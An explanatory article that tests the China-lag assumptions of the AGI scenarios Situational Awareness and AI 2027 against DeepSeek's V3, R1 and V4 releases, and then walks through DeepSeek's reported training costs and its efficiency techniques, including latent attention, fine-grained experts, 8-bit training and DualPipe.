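# DeepSeek, Chinese open-weight models and the China lag assumed in AGI scenarios

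## What did AGI scenarios assume about how far behind China is?

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab that became widely known in January 2025 with its model R1. R1 rivalled o1, which the American company OpenAI had released about a month earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and other Chinese labs have since published strong models in the same way. Some forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people do, before 2030. To describe how that would happen, they had to guess how far Chinese labs trail American ones and how the Chinese labs might catch up, and the Chinese releases test those guesses.

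The two best-known accounts are *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the first in June 2024, when few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published the second in April 2025, three months after R1. Both accounts treat China as a real contender and depict it stealing from American labs. They differ on what holds China back, which is algorithms in *Situational Awareness* and computing power in *AI 2027*.

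### Terms

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Leading American companies mostly keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data and code private.

Compute is processing power. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. They often measure a country's or company's stock of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard top chip of 2024. More compute usually makes a model more capable, but so do better methods and data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. Aschenbrenner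 estimated that it grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a lab needs roughly a third of the compute to get the same result a year later. He attributes at least half of AI progress to algorithms, and AI 2027 attributes about half to them. A lab short of chips can therefore narrow the gap by using better algorithms, whether it develops them itself or gets them from others.

Spillover is the spread of ideas between labs through papers, conversation, staff who change employers, and outsiders who reconstruct a method from what they can see of the product. Distillation is narrower and means that a lab trains its own model on the outputs of another model. It is unauthorized if the other model's owner forbids it, but even then the lab doesn't obtain the weights. Weight theft means copying the weights themselves from the owner's computers. This gives the thief the whole model at once,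 and the thief needs only enough chips to run it.

The frontier is the most capable set of models at a given date, and a follower's lag is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Yi-Large, a Chinese model that seemed to be in GPT-4's class on LMSys, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It reached that level more than a year after GPT-4 came out, so its lag was more than a year. Researchers also score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. To convert a difference in scores into a lag, they have to work out how long the frontier took to gain those points.

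### Situational Awareness, June 2024

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. Lawfare reported that when he released his book-length manuscript, he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. He thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that a lead of even months might then decide the military balance. He argued that the United States could pause to make its systems safe if it had a two-year lead, but would have no margin to do so with a lead of two months.

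In the manuscript's China chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he ranks the Chinese models of the time at best with the second tier of American labs, and describes one, Yi-34B, as essentially Meta's open model Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. He doesn't forecast the future lag in months. In the security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he expects American labs to be years ahead by default, an advantage he equates to having 10 to 100 times as much compute.

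He did not expect that default to last, because he thought China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He thought China could compete on compute. Chinese factories could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the generation of Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's chips for the same performance, which he thought China could afford, but he left open how many such chips it could make. He expected electricity for the largest clusters to be scarcer than chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He gave no figure for China's share of the world's compute.

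Algorithms were the harder part, since the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. He expected the gaps between countries, and between closed and open models, to grow unless those advances leaked. But he thought security at the American labs was so poor that the key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months. Some people objected that a stolen recipe is useless without its creators' know-how. He replied that Chinese labs had already shown they could run large training jobs, and that the recipe on top (the model's architecture, the right scaling laws) could be explained in a one-hour call.

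He also considered the theft of model weights, which he treated as the worse case. He wrote that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would have done little for China, but a stolen copy of a model that can automate AI research would wipe out any American lead. Still, he thought stealing methods was the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

Aschenbrenner credited Chinese labs with engineering skill but little inventiveness. He most wanted to keep secret the methods that would take models beyond training on text, including reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Without these breakthroughs, he wrote, China would be "stuck at the data wall", the point where more compute no longer helps because the training text has run out. If a Chinese lab found such a method on its own, that would be a much more serious problem for his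 account than for AI 2027.

### AI 2027, April 2025

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a month-by-month story informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It places the other companies 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. OpenBrain's Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, represents DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese AI companies.

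In the scenario, OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 in early 2026 to speed up its algorithmic research by 50%. By then, competitors have matched the older Agent-0, one of them with an open-weight model. In mid-2026, China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute, obtained through smuggling, purchases of older chips and production of domestic chips about three years behind the best. China's DeepCent does "very impressive work with limited compute" and is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models.

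In AI 2027, DeepCent narrows its lag to six months largely through its own skill, with some help from stolen algorithmic secrets. The common complaint that the scenario let Chinese labs advance only by theft is therefore wrong. The six-month figure also takes R1 into account. According to a footnote, R1 came out only a month after o1, but the true gap was probably wider because OpenAI must have had something comparable internally some months before o1's release. The lag is thus relative to models that the public had not seen.

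China's government then nationalizes AI research. The companies begin to share ideas, data and chips under DeepCent's lead, and this collective soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute. Over 80% of new chips go to a single protected site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China still falls further behind, because its weaker models give its researchers less help. Once AI does part of the research, a small lag keeps growing and DeepCent can no longer keep up through skill alone, which is the reason for the theft.

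In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain has not released the model, which can triple the pace of the company's algorithmic research. The spies use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and copy some 4% of the roughly three-terabyte file from each. The whole operation takes under two hours. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in response, but they do little damage because 40% of China's AI compute is already inside a protected zone.

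In AI 2027, the stolen model lets China catch up only briefly. By August 2027, China has 10% of the world's compute, while American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and progresses at half its pace, mainly because it has too few chips, and the gap is more likely to grow than shrink.

In the scenario, a two-month lag in mid-2027 represents more algorithmic progress than a six-month lag in mid-2026, because OpenBrain's research speeds up. In mid-2026, its algorithmic research runs at about 1.5 times the pace of unaided humans, so a six-month lag equals about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. The pace reaches 10 times the human one in June 2027 and 25 times in August, so a two-month lag equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. This matters when comparing the scenario with real data, because a shorter lag can go with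 a larger difference in what the models can do.

### Why compute decides in AI 2027

In *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on chips, Romeo Dean (2025) estimated that China used 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024, and that only a fifth of that, about 3% of the world total, went to AGI development. He projected that China's share of world compute would stay roughly constant, at around 12%, through 2027. In the scenario, the portion of China's compute that serves one project changes.

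Many readers thought this underrated China. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, replied in *Why America Wins*, which puts the 2024 split of compute at 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an independent dataset of 500 machines, gives similar shares, with about 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China. China's absolute stock is less certain. Two separate estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the 3 million that AI 2027 has for mid-2026, but the writers are confident of their number only to within an order of magnitude. They could not see how much compute China smuggles in or rents abroad.

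AI Futures Project gives two reasons why America would lead by only a few months despite a fivefold compute advantage. The first is that American compute is split among companies. Google, which probably has the most, holds about 15% of the world's total, and OpenAI holds 5 to 10%. DeepSeek has barely 1%, but if China pooled most of its share, one project could have 10%, against 15 to 20% for the American leader. The second is that labs in both countries constantly learn from each other's models, papers and former employees, which is also AI Futures Project's explanation for why the big companies are within about a year of one another. On this account, ordinary leakage explains much of why China is close even before the weight theft.

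They praised R1 for its performance at its price, but did not take it as a sign that China led in algorithms, because by their comparison Western models from about the same time probably performed better for the price. They also did not expect talent to make up for having fewer chips. In their model, a research workforce a thousand times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress by a factor of only 25, because experiments still have to wait for compute. Having two to four times as many people would therefore barely help China. But the 25 comes from their own model, so it shows how strongly they hold the assumption that talent can't make up for chips, and is weak evidence that the assumption is true.

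The texts also differ slightly on the lag. The follow-up describes China as 3 to 6 months behind through 2028, but in the scenario itself China is two months behind in August 2027 and again in October. The figures are probably approximate.

### Four claims to test

The assumption about China contains four separate claims, and one can fail while the others hold.

1. The best Chinese lab is about six months behind in mid-2026. Outsiders can check this only against released models, while AI 2027 counts unreleased ones as well, so a somewhat shorter public lag would still fit.
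2. The lag stays in a narrow band: some months, neither years nor zero. Aschenbrenner's default was different, a growing American lead unless secrets leaked.
3. China catches up by particular channels. Aschenbrenner has stolen methods above all. AI 2027 has Chinese efficiency, leaked methods and then stolen weights. Neither gives distillation of American models a part in China's progress. It does have one in a later pair of scenarios for 2028 from Anthropic, an American lab that competes with the Chinese ones. Anthropic attributes China's closeness to distillation and to evasion of export controls, the American limits on chip sales, and argues that action against both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.
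4. Compute sets the limit, however clever the methods. This is AI 2027's claim. Aschenbrenner thought China might well end up with more compute than America. If Chinese labs kept pace for years on a small and shrinking share of the world's chips, the claim would be in trouble.

As of October 2026, some of the scenarios' dates have passed. Aschenbrenner's window for the leak of key breakthroughs closed in June 2026. AI 2027's description of mid-2026, in which China is six months behind, has 12% of compute and begins nationalization, can also be checked against what happened. Its later predictions can't be checked yet. The scenario's first theft of weights, that of Agent-2, comes in February 2027, so a lack of known thefts so far would not count against it. The lag shrinks to two months in August 2027.

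AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than what comes after. When AI Futures Project published it, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were later. It would therefore prove little if the theft did not happen on schedule. But the group concedes that if AI begins to speed up its own development only in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, because by then it may be mass-producing its own advanced chips.

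## What did DeepSeek release in the winter of 2024–25, and what did it cost?

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China. High-Flyer made DeepSeek a separate company in May 2023 and funded it alone, because outside investors couldn't see how the company would make money. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which had about 150 employees by January 2025.

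In December 2024, DeepSeek published V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its weights, 37 billion, for each token (a word or part of a word). In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company described V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading general-purpose models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave its training cost as $5.576 million. The release drew little public attention in the United States.

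R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built it from V3 by adding reinforcement learning, so that the model reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 does. DeepSeek published scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. But DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

The stock market reacted several days later. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares closing prices on 24 and 27 January. Nvidia fell 17.0%, losing about $600 billion in market value, and an index of chip companies fell 9.1%, but the S&P 500 fell only 1.5% and Meta rose. This pattern fits what commentators said at the time, which was that forecasts of chip sales were too high if a model this good needed so little computing. Taboga doesn't claim that DeepSeek caused the whole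 fall, since companies were also reporting their earnings that week.

### What the $5.576 million pays for

DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying its chips' running hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chip was Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The table also shows the hours DeepSeek later reported for R1, priced at the same rate.

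| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental first version of R1 | about 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1 | about 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Preparing data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
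| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **about 147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

Many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the number of hours. Outsiders can check it roughly, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight and token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out the corrections. V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

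6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists V3 at 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Ege Erdil estimated that an H800 can perform 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that makes about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the training run used about 23% of the chips' capacity. This rate isn't impressive, so Erdil thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much. He attributed the cost largely to the time that chips spend exchanging data in a mixture-of-experts model, and he found no evidence of underreporting.

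*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result using general formulas for training costs, which predict that training V3 would take 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. On this evidence, V3 fits the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its training cost.

Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, accepted the $6 million figure while pointing out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on. Twice as many tokens would have raised the cost of the run to about $11 million, so V3 would have been cheap to train even if DeepSeek had greatly understated the count.

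### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek's report states that the sum excludes earlier research and trial runs. The sum also leaves out salaries and prices chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour, although the company mostly runs its own data centres. DeepSeek also tuned V3 partly on the outputs of an internal model from the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours it counts for tuning can hardly include that model's training.

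Patel and his co-authors compared the $6 million to one item on a product's bill of materials. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. If that is right, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 for 55 days were about 4% of the total. They put total server spending at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million.

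These totals don't measure what V3 cost either, because High-Flyer uses some of the chips for trading and DeepSeek uses others to serve customers and work on later models. Amodei's estimate of about $1 billion for the chips doesn't independently support the totals, since he started from the same reported fleet of 50,000 and said he couldn't be certain of it. Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. They vary this much partly because there is no agreed way to decide how much of a laboratory's research spending to count toward one model.

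The number of chips DeepSeek had matters more for the scenarios than the $6 million figure does. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, while AI Futures Project assumed that OpenAI had at least five times DeepSeek's compute. If Amodei was closer, V3 came from a well-equipped laboratory, so it is only weak evidence that good methods can replace chips.

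### The separate figure for R1

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 at its release. Patel and his co-authors thought DeepSeek deliberately left it out, because the true number would show that the company had more chips than people believed. Erdil estimated from the paper that the first round of reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and that everything between V3 and R1 cost about $1 million.

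DeepSeek's own figure was $294,000, published in September 2025 in the supplement to Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. The breakdown in the paper's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 512 H800s running for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. The figure doesn't include DeepSeek's tests of the method on a smaller model, which used A100s.

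If the reported hours are right, Erdil's estimate was too high. Even at full theoretical speed, the chips that trained R1-Zero could have performed only about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in that time. He had warned that he didn't know how many answers the model generated at each step and that this could easily double his result. The reported hours also make it less likely that R1 needed a large hidden cluster, though only DeepSeek can confirm them.

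Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the $294,000 for R1 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. Some news reports presented the $294,000 as R1's whole cost. Together the two runs cost about $5.9 million at the rental price DeepSeek used.

### Comparison with American models

The clearest comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, because Meta also published its chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts them at 30.84 million on H100s, 11 times as many as V3 used, for similar or worse performance.

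Comparisons in dollars make the difference look larger than it was. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By that estimate, Llama cost 30 times as much as V3. But at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour, Llama's chip-hours would have cost about $62 million, which brings the ratio back to 11. The rest of the difference comes from different ways of pricing the chips.

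Outsiders have to estimate the compute used to train the closed American models. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a figure it marks as speculative. It lists R1 at 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about a seventh of Sonnet's total and a fifth of GPT-4's. The R1 figure seems to include Erdil's high estimate for the reinforcement learning, but most of the compute went into V3, so a lower estimate would change the total only slightly.

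The comparison most people wanted, R1 against o1, is the least certain because OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used R1's reinforcement learning as a baseline to guess at o1's, so its estimate can't show how much more efficient R1 was.

R1's low price also doesn't establish how much it cost to run. Erdil attributed most of the 27-fold price difference between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's small one. Patel and his co-authors also thought DeepSeek was selling access at cost to win customers. They noted that Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released a month before R1, was cheaper still.

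### Was the saving ahead of the trend?

Because algorithmic efficiency rises every year, a model that costs less than its predecessors is not by itself a surprise. Amodei argued in his essay, published on 29 January 2025, that V3 was "on-trend at best". His argument has four steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about 4 per year. This is his guess. In 2020 his team published an estimate of 1.68 per year for better algorithms alone, and he thinks progress has sped up since.
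2. The American models to compare with were about a year old, so an equally good new model should cost a third to a quarter as much.
3. V3 was somewhat worse than they were, by an amount he equated to another factor of 2 in cost. An eightfold saving would therefore be normal.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3 at $5.6 million saved no more than that.

The last step holds if Sonnet cost less than about $45 million, eight times V3's cost. But Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, which puts the two 7 to 10 months apart. If costs fall by a factor of 4 per year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. The extra factor of 2 for quality brings the normal saving to a factor of 4.5 to 6.3, so V3 is ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than $25 to 35 million. Amodei's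 description of Sonnet's cost doesn't establish whether it did.

The factor for quality matters even more. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it beat the trend as long as Sonnet cost more than about $18 million to train. DeepSeek reported that V3 was slightly behind Sonnet on software engineering and behind it on factual knowledge in English, but ahead in mathematics and competition programming. Amodei thought Sonnet was much better at real-world coding. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the March 2025 update of V3 scores 136.5 and the October 2024 version of Sonnet scores 134.1, but the margins of error overlap, and the updated model is not the one DeepSeek released in December.

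If "a few $10M's" means $20 to 50 million, these assumptions place V3 anywhere from about five months behind the trend to a year ahead of it. Amodei's conclusion is possible but stronger than his public numbers support. The same assumptions rule out a saving of a hundredfold or more, which headlines implied by comparing $6 million with the billions that American companies spend. Patel and his co-authors also saw the falling cost as normal, though they credited DeepSeek with reaching this combination of price and quality first. Compared with Meta, DeepSeek was far ahead of the trend. It achieved an 11-fold saving in chip time within five months, while a trend of fourfold per year would give less than a twofold saving over that period. But this may show mainly that Llama was an inefficient model.

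Amodei was less impressed by R1 than by V3. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that small sums still bought large gains, and he expected this to end once companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Patel and his co-authors also expected followers to take longer to catch up as spending grew. Both explanations imply that R1 came close to o1 partly because of its timing.

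Amodei had a stake in the answer. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, which he had urged the government to tighten a few weeks earlier. The case for those controls would have been much weaker if DeepSeek had shown that a frontier model needs little compute. Amodei argued that companies spend every saving on training better models, so the most capable systems would soon need millions of chips. He thought the controls could keep China from getting that many, even if tens of thousands got past them.

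The replies mostly did not dispute Amodei's arithmetic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a blog post on the essay, Willison (2025) noted that Amodei never mentions that DeepSeek releases its weights openly. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter objected that he ignores R1-Zero, which some researchers considered more important than R1. Another thought that China could steal the first very capable models, although it might then lack the chips to run them at scale.

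Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may speed up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals, and so denied that the controls were the main reason for its innovations. Liang, however, had said that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

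## Which techniques made DeepSeek's models cheap, and whose ideas were they?

DeepSeek's models are Transformers, a type of model that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that the American labs also use. A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (7,168 in V3) and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. The feed-forward part, which holds most of the weights, then processes each token separately.

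DeepSeek's attention techniques mainly make a model cheaper to run, while its version of mixture-of-experts makes a model cheaper both to train and to run. DeepSeek also trained with numbers stored in fewer bits and scheduled the work so that its chips spent less time waiting for data.

### Latent attention

When a model writes a token, attention computes a query for it and compares the query with the key of each earlier token. The better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. Many units called heads do this in parallel. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the system stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explains that the time needed to read the cache from memory limits how fast the model can write.

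V3 has 128 heads, and each head's key and value consist of 128 numbers. Standard attention would therefore store, for each token in each layer:

128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers

Multi-head latent attention first multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers by a learned matrix, which compresses them to 512. The system stores only these, and further learned matrices turn them back into a separate key and value for each head. Training adjusts all the matrices together, so the model learns which information to keep. The position of the token in the text goes into an extra key of 64 numbers, which all heads share. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives these dimensions, and they add up to:

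512 + 64 = 576 numbers

V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, about 57 times fewer than it would without the method DeepSeek introduced in V2, its 2024 model. An outside survey, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), lists the same figure for V2. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, one token takes up about 70 kilobytes instead of 4 megabytes. A text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, needs 9 gigabytes instead of 512.

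But the factor of 57 overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because its competitors did not use standard attention either. Noam Shazeer of Google proposed in 2019 that all heads share one set of keys and values, and other Google researchers later let groups of heads share a set. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, Llama 3.1 405B, which uses such groups, stores 516 kilobytes per token, 7.3 times as much as V3. About a factor of two comes from Llama having 126 layers to V3's 61. Per layer, Llama stores 3.6 times as much as V3 does with latent attention.

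Google's researchers had already found that attention heads don't need fully separate memories. DeepSeek's idea was to store a compressed version from which each head can rebuild its own keys and values. DeepSeek claims that this method, latent attention, works about as well as standard attention. Its V3 report cites V2 as evidence and adds no test of latent attention alone.

### Many small experts

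A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates only the few that score highest. In V3, 58 of the 61 layers work this way. Each has 256 experts from which the router picks eight, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

Shazeer and other Google researchers used experts in large language models in 2017, and Google scaled up the method in GShard and the Switch Transformer. DeepSeek made two changes in early 2024. It divided the network into more, smaller experts, which allows many more combinations, and it set aside shared experts that every token uses.

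Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses every weight for every token. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so this tenfold difference explains most of why Llama needed 11 times as many chip-hours. Each of DeepSeek's chips did only about a tenth more useful calculation per hour than each of Meta's. Most of DeepSeek's best-documented saving therefore comes from an approach that Google had published seven years earlier and that Meta had not used for Llama.

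Without a correction, training a mixture-of-experts model tends to send most tokens to a few experts, while the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To counter this, Google added a penalty for uneven use to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A strong penalty makes the model worse, because training then optimizes partly for even use instead of better predictions.

DeepSeek replaced most of the penalty with a correction to the router:

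1. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score before it picks the top eight.
2. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of overused experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount.
3. The bias affects only which experts run. The original score still determines how much each one contributes to the result.

DeepSeek tested the correction by training the same model with and without it. It did the same for multi-token prediction, in which the model also learns to predict the token after the next one. Researchers at Meta had proposed a version of this technique in 2024. The table shows the scores of the larger test models, which had about 229 billion weights.

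| Test | Balancing by penalty | Balancing by bias | One token predicted | Two tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.3 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 37.2 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 40.2 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 53.7 |

Both changes improved scores in mathematics and programming and slightly lowered the score for general knowledge. DeepSeek gives no margins of error, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of six points means ten more problems solved. Multi-token prediction also speeds up the finished model, which can predict a second token and then check it. According to Zhao and colleagues, 80 to 90% of these predictions are right, so the model generates text 1.8 times as fast.

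Another of DeepSeek's experiments suggests that the gain came from letting the model use experts unevenly within a single text, so that some can specialize in code, for instance, rather than from dropping the penalty. The usual penalty pushes the model to use experts evenly within each text. DeepSeek also tried a penalty that encourages even use only across a whole batch of texts, which still allows uneven use within each one. In models with a billion weights, the loss was 2.258 with the usual penalty and 2.253 with either the bias or the batch-wide penalty. Models with three billion weights showed the same pattern.

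### Shorter numbers and slower connections

Large models usually train with 16-bit numbers. In theory, 8-bit numbers double the speed of calculation and halve the memory, but they cover a narrow range. Standard practice was to scale a whole matrix so that its largest number just fit, so a single extreme number squeezed all the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately, using groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and 128-by-128 blocks for the weights.

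DeepSeek's engineers also found a problem in Nvidia's chips, which keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up the products of 8-bit numbers. In a trial with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of up to almost 2%. The engineers therefore moved the running total to more precise parts of the chip after every 128 terms. They kept the most sensitive steps, such as attention and routing, at higher precision.

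DeepSeek tested the method on two models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion weights, training each on roughly a trillion tokens. Their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training, which DeepSeek considers no larger than random variation between runs.

Much of this also had precedents. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, and American chip and software companies had published number formats with similar small groups in 2023. Nvidia announced support for those formats in its next generation of chips before V3 came out, so Nvidia did not take the idea from DeepSeek. Zhao and colleagues claim only that no earlier open large model had been trained this way, and closed labs may have done it without disclosing it.

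DeepSeek's work on communication between chips responds most directly to export controls. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel between chips. For V3, this exchange would have taken about as long as the calculation itself. The H800's connections slowed it further, because Nvidia had cut their speed within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the controls.

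DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which divides the work on each batch into calculation and data exchange, and pairs two batches so that the chips calculate for one while exchanging data for the other. Batches enter the stack of layers from both ends, which leaves fewer idle gaps. By DeepSeek's formula, V3's 16 groups of layers would have 15 idle slots under an older schedule and seven under DualPipe, although the slots differ in length. But the chips have to hold two copies of the weights. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, to reduce traffic on the slow network between them.

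DualPipe builds on earlier schedules from American, Swiss and Singaporean researchers. DeepSeek reports that nearly all of the data exchange between chips took place during calculation, but it did not publish the training speed with and without DualPipe, so it is hard to say how much the technique saved. For a later version, used for running models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on the next generation, gives a speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times in ordinary use, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek also calculates that one gigabyte per second of connection speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and advises chip makers not to add bandwidth beyond that. If that is right, restricting connection speed is a weak way to hold back a lab with good engineers.

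### Sparse attention and V4

Latent attention shrinks the stored memory, but V3 still compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total computation for attention. This matters more for models that reason at length or do long tasks with tools.

DeepSeek addressed the problem in V3.2, released in 2025. A small module, the indexer, quickly scores all earlier tokens, and full attention then uses only those with the highest scores. The indexer still processes the whole text, but its calculations require much less computation. Longformer, an American design from 2020, had already made attention sparse by restricting most tokens to a window of neighbours, which saves computation but loses distant information. DeepSeek's indexer can select tokens from anywhere in the text.

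V4, from 2026, shortens the text before attention searches it. It comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion weights (49 billion active) and Flash with 284 billion (13 billion active), and both accept a million tokens. Most layers alternate between two kinds of attention. One merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and an indexer chooses which entries to use. The other merges those of every 128 tokens and uses all the entries. At a million tokens, Pro uses 1,024 of 250,000 entries in one layer and all of about 7,800 in the next. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

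DeepSeek estimates that at this length, Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the memory that V3.2 needed. For Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. An outside paper on speeding up the model, *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026), points out that earlier researchers had also compressed the context while a model writes. According to the paper, V4 differs in doing the compression inside attention itself, at two levels of detail.

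V4 also relies on two ideas that came to DeepSeek by way of other Chinese companies. One changes the path that carries each token's numbers past a layer, so that the layer only adds to them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had proposed widening this path into several parallel streams, which the model mixes at each layer using a learned matrix. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, because repeated mixing can amplify the numbers. It solved this by requiring the matrix to have no negative entries and each row and column to add up to 1. Mixing then only averages the streams, so it can't amplify them however many layers there are.

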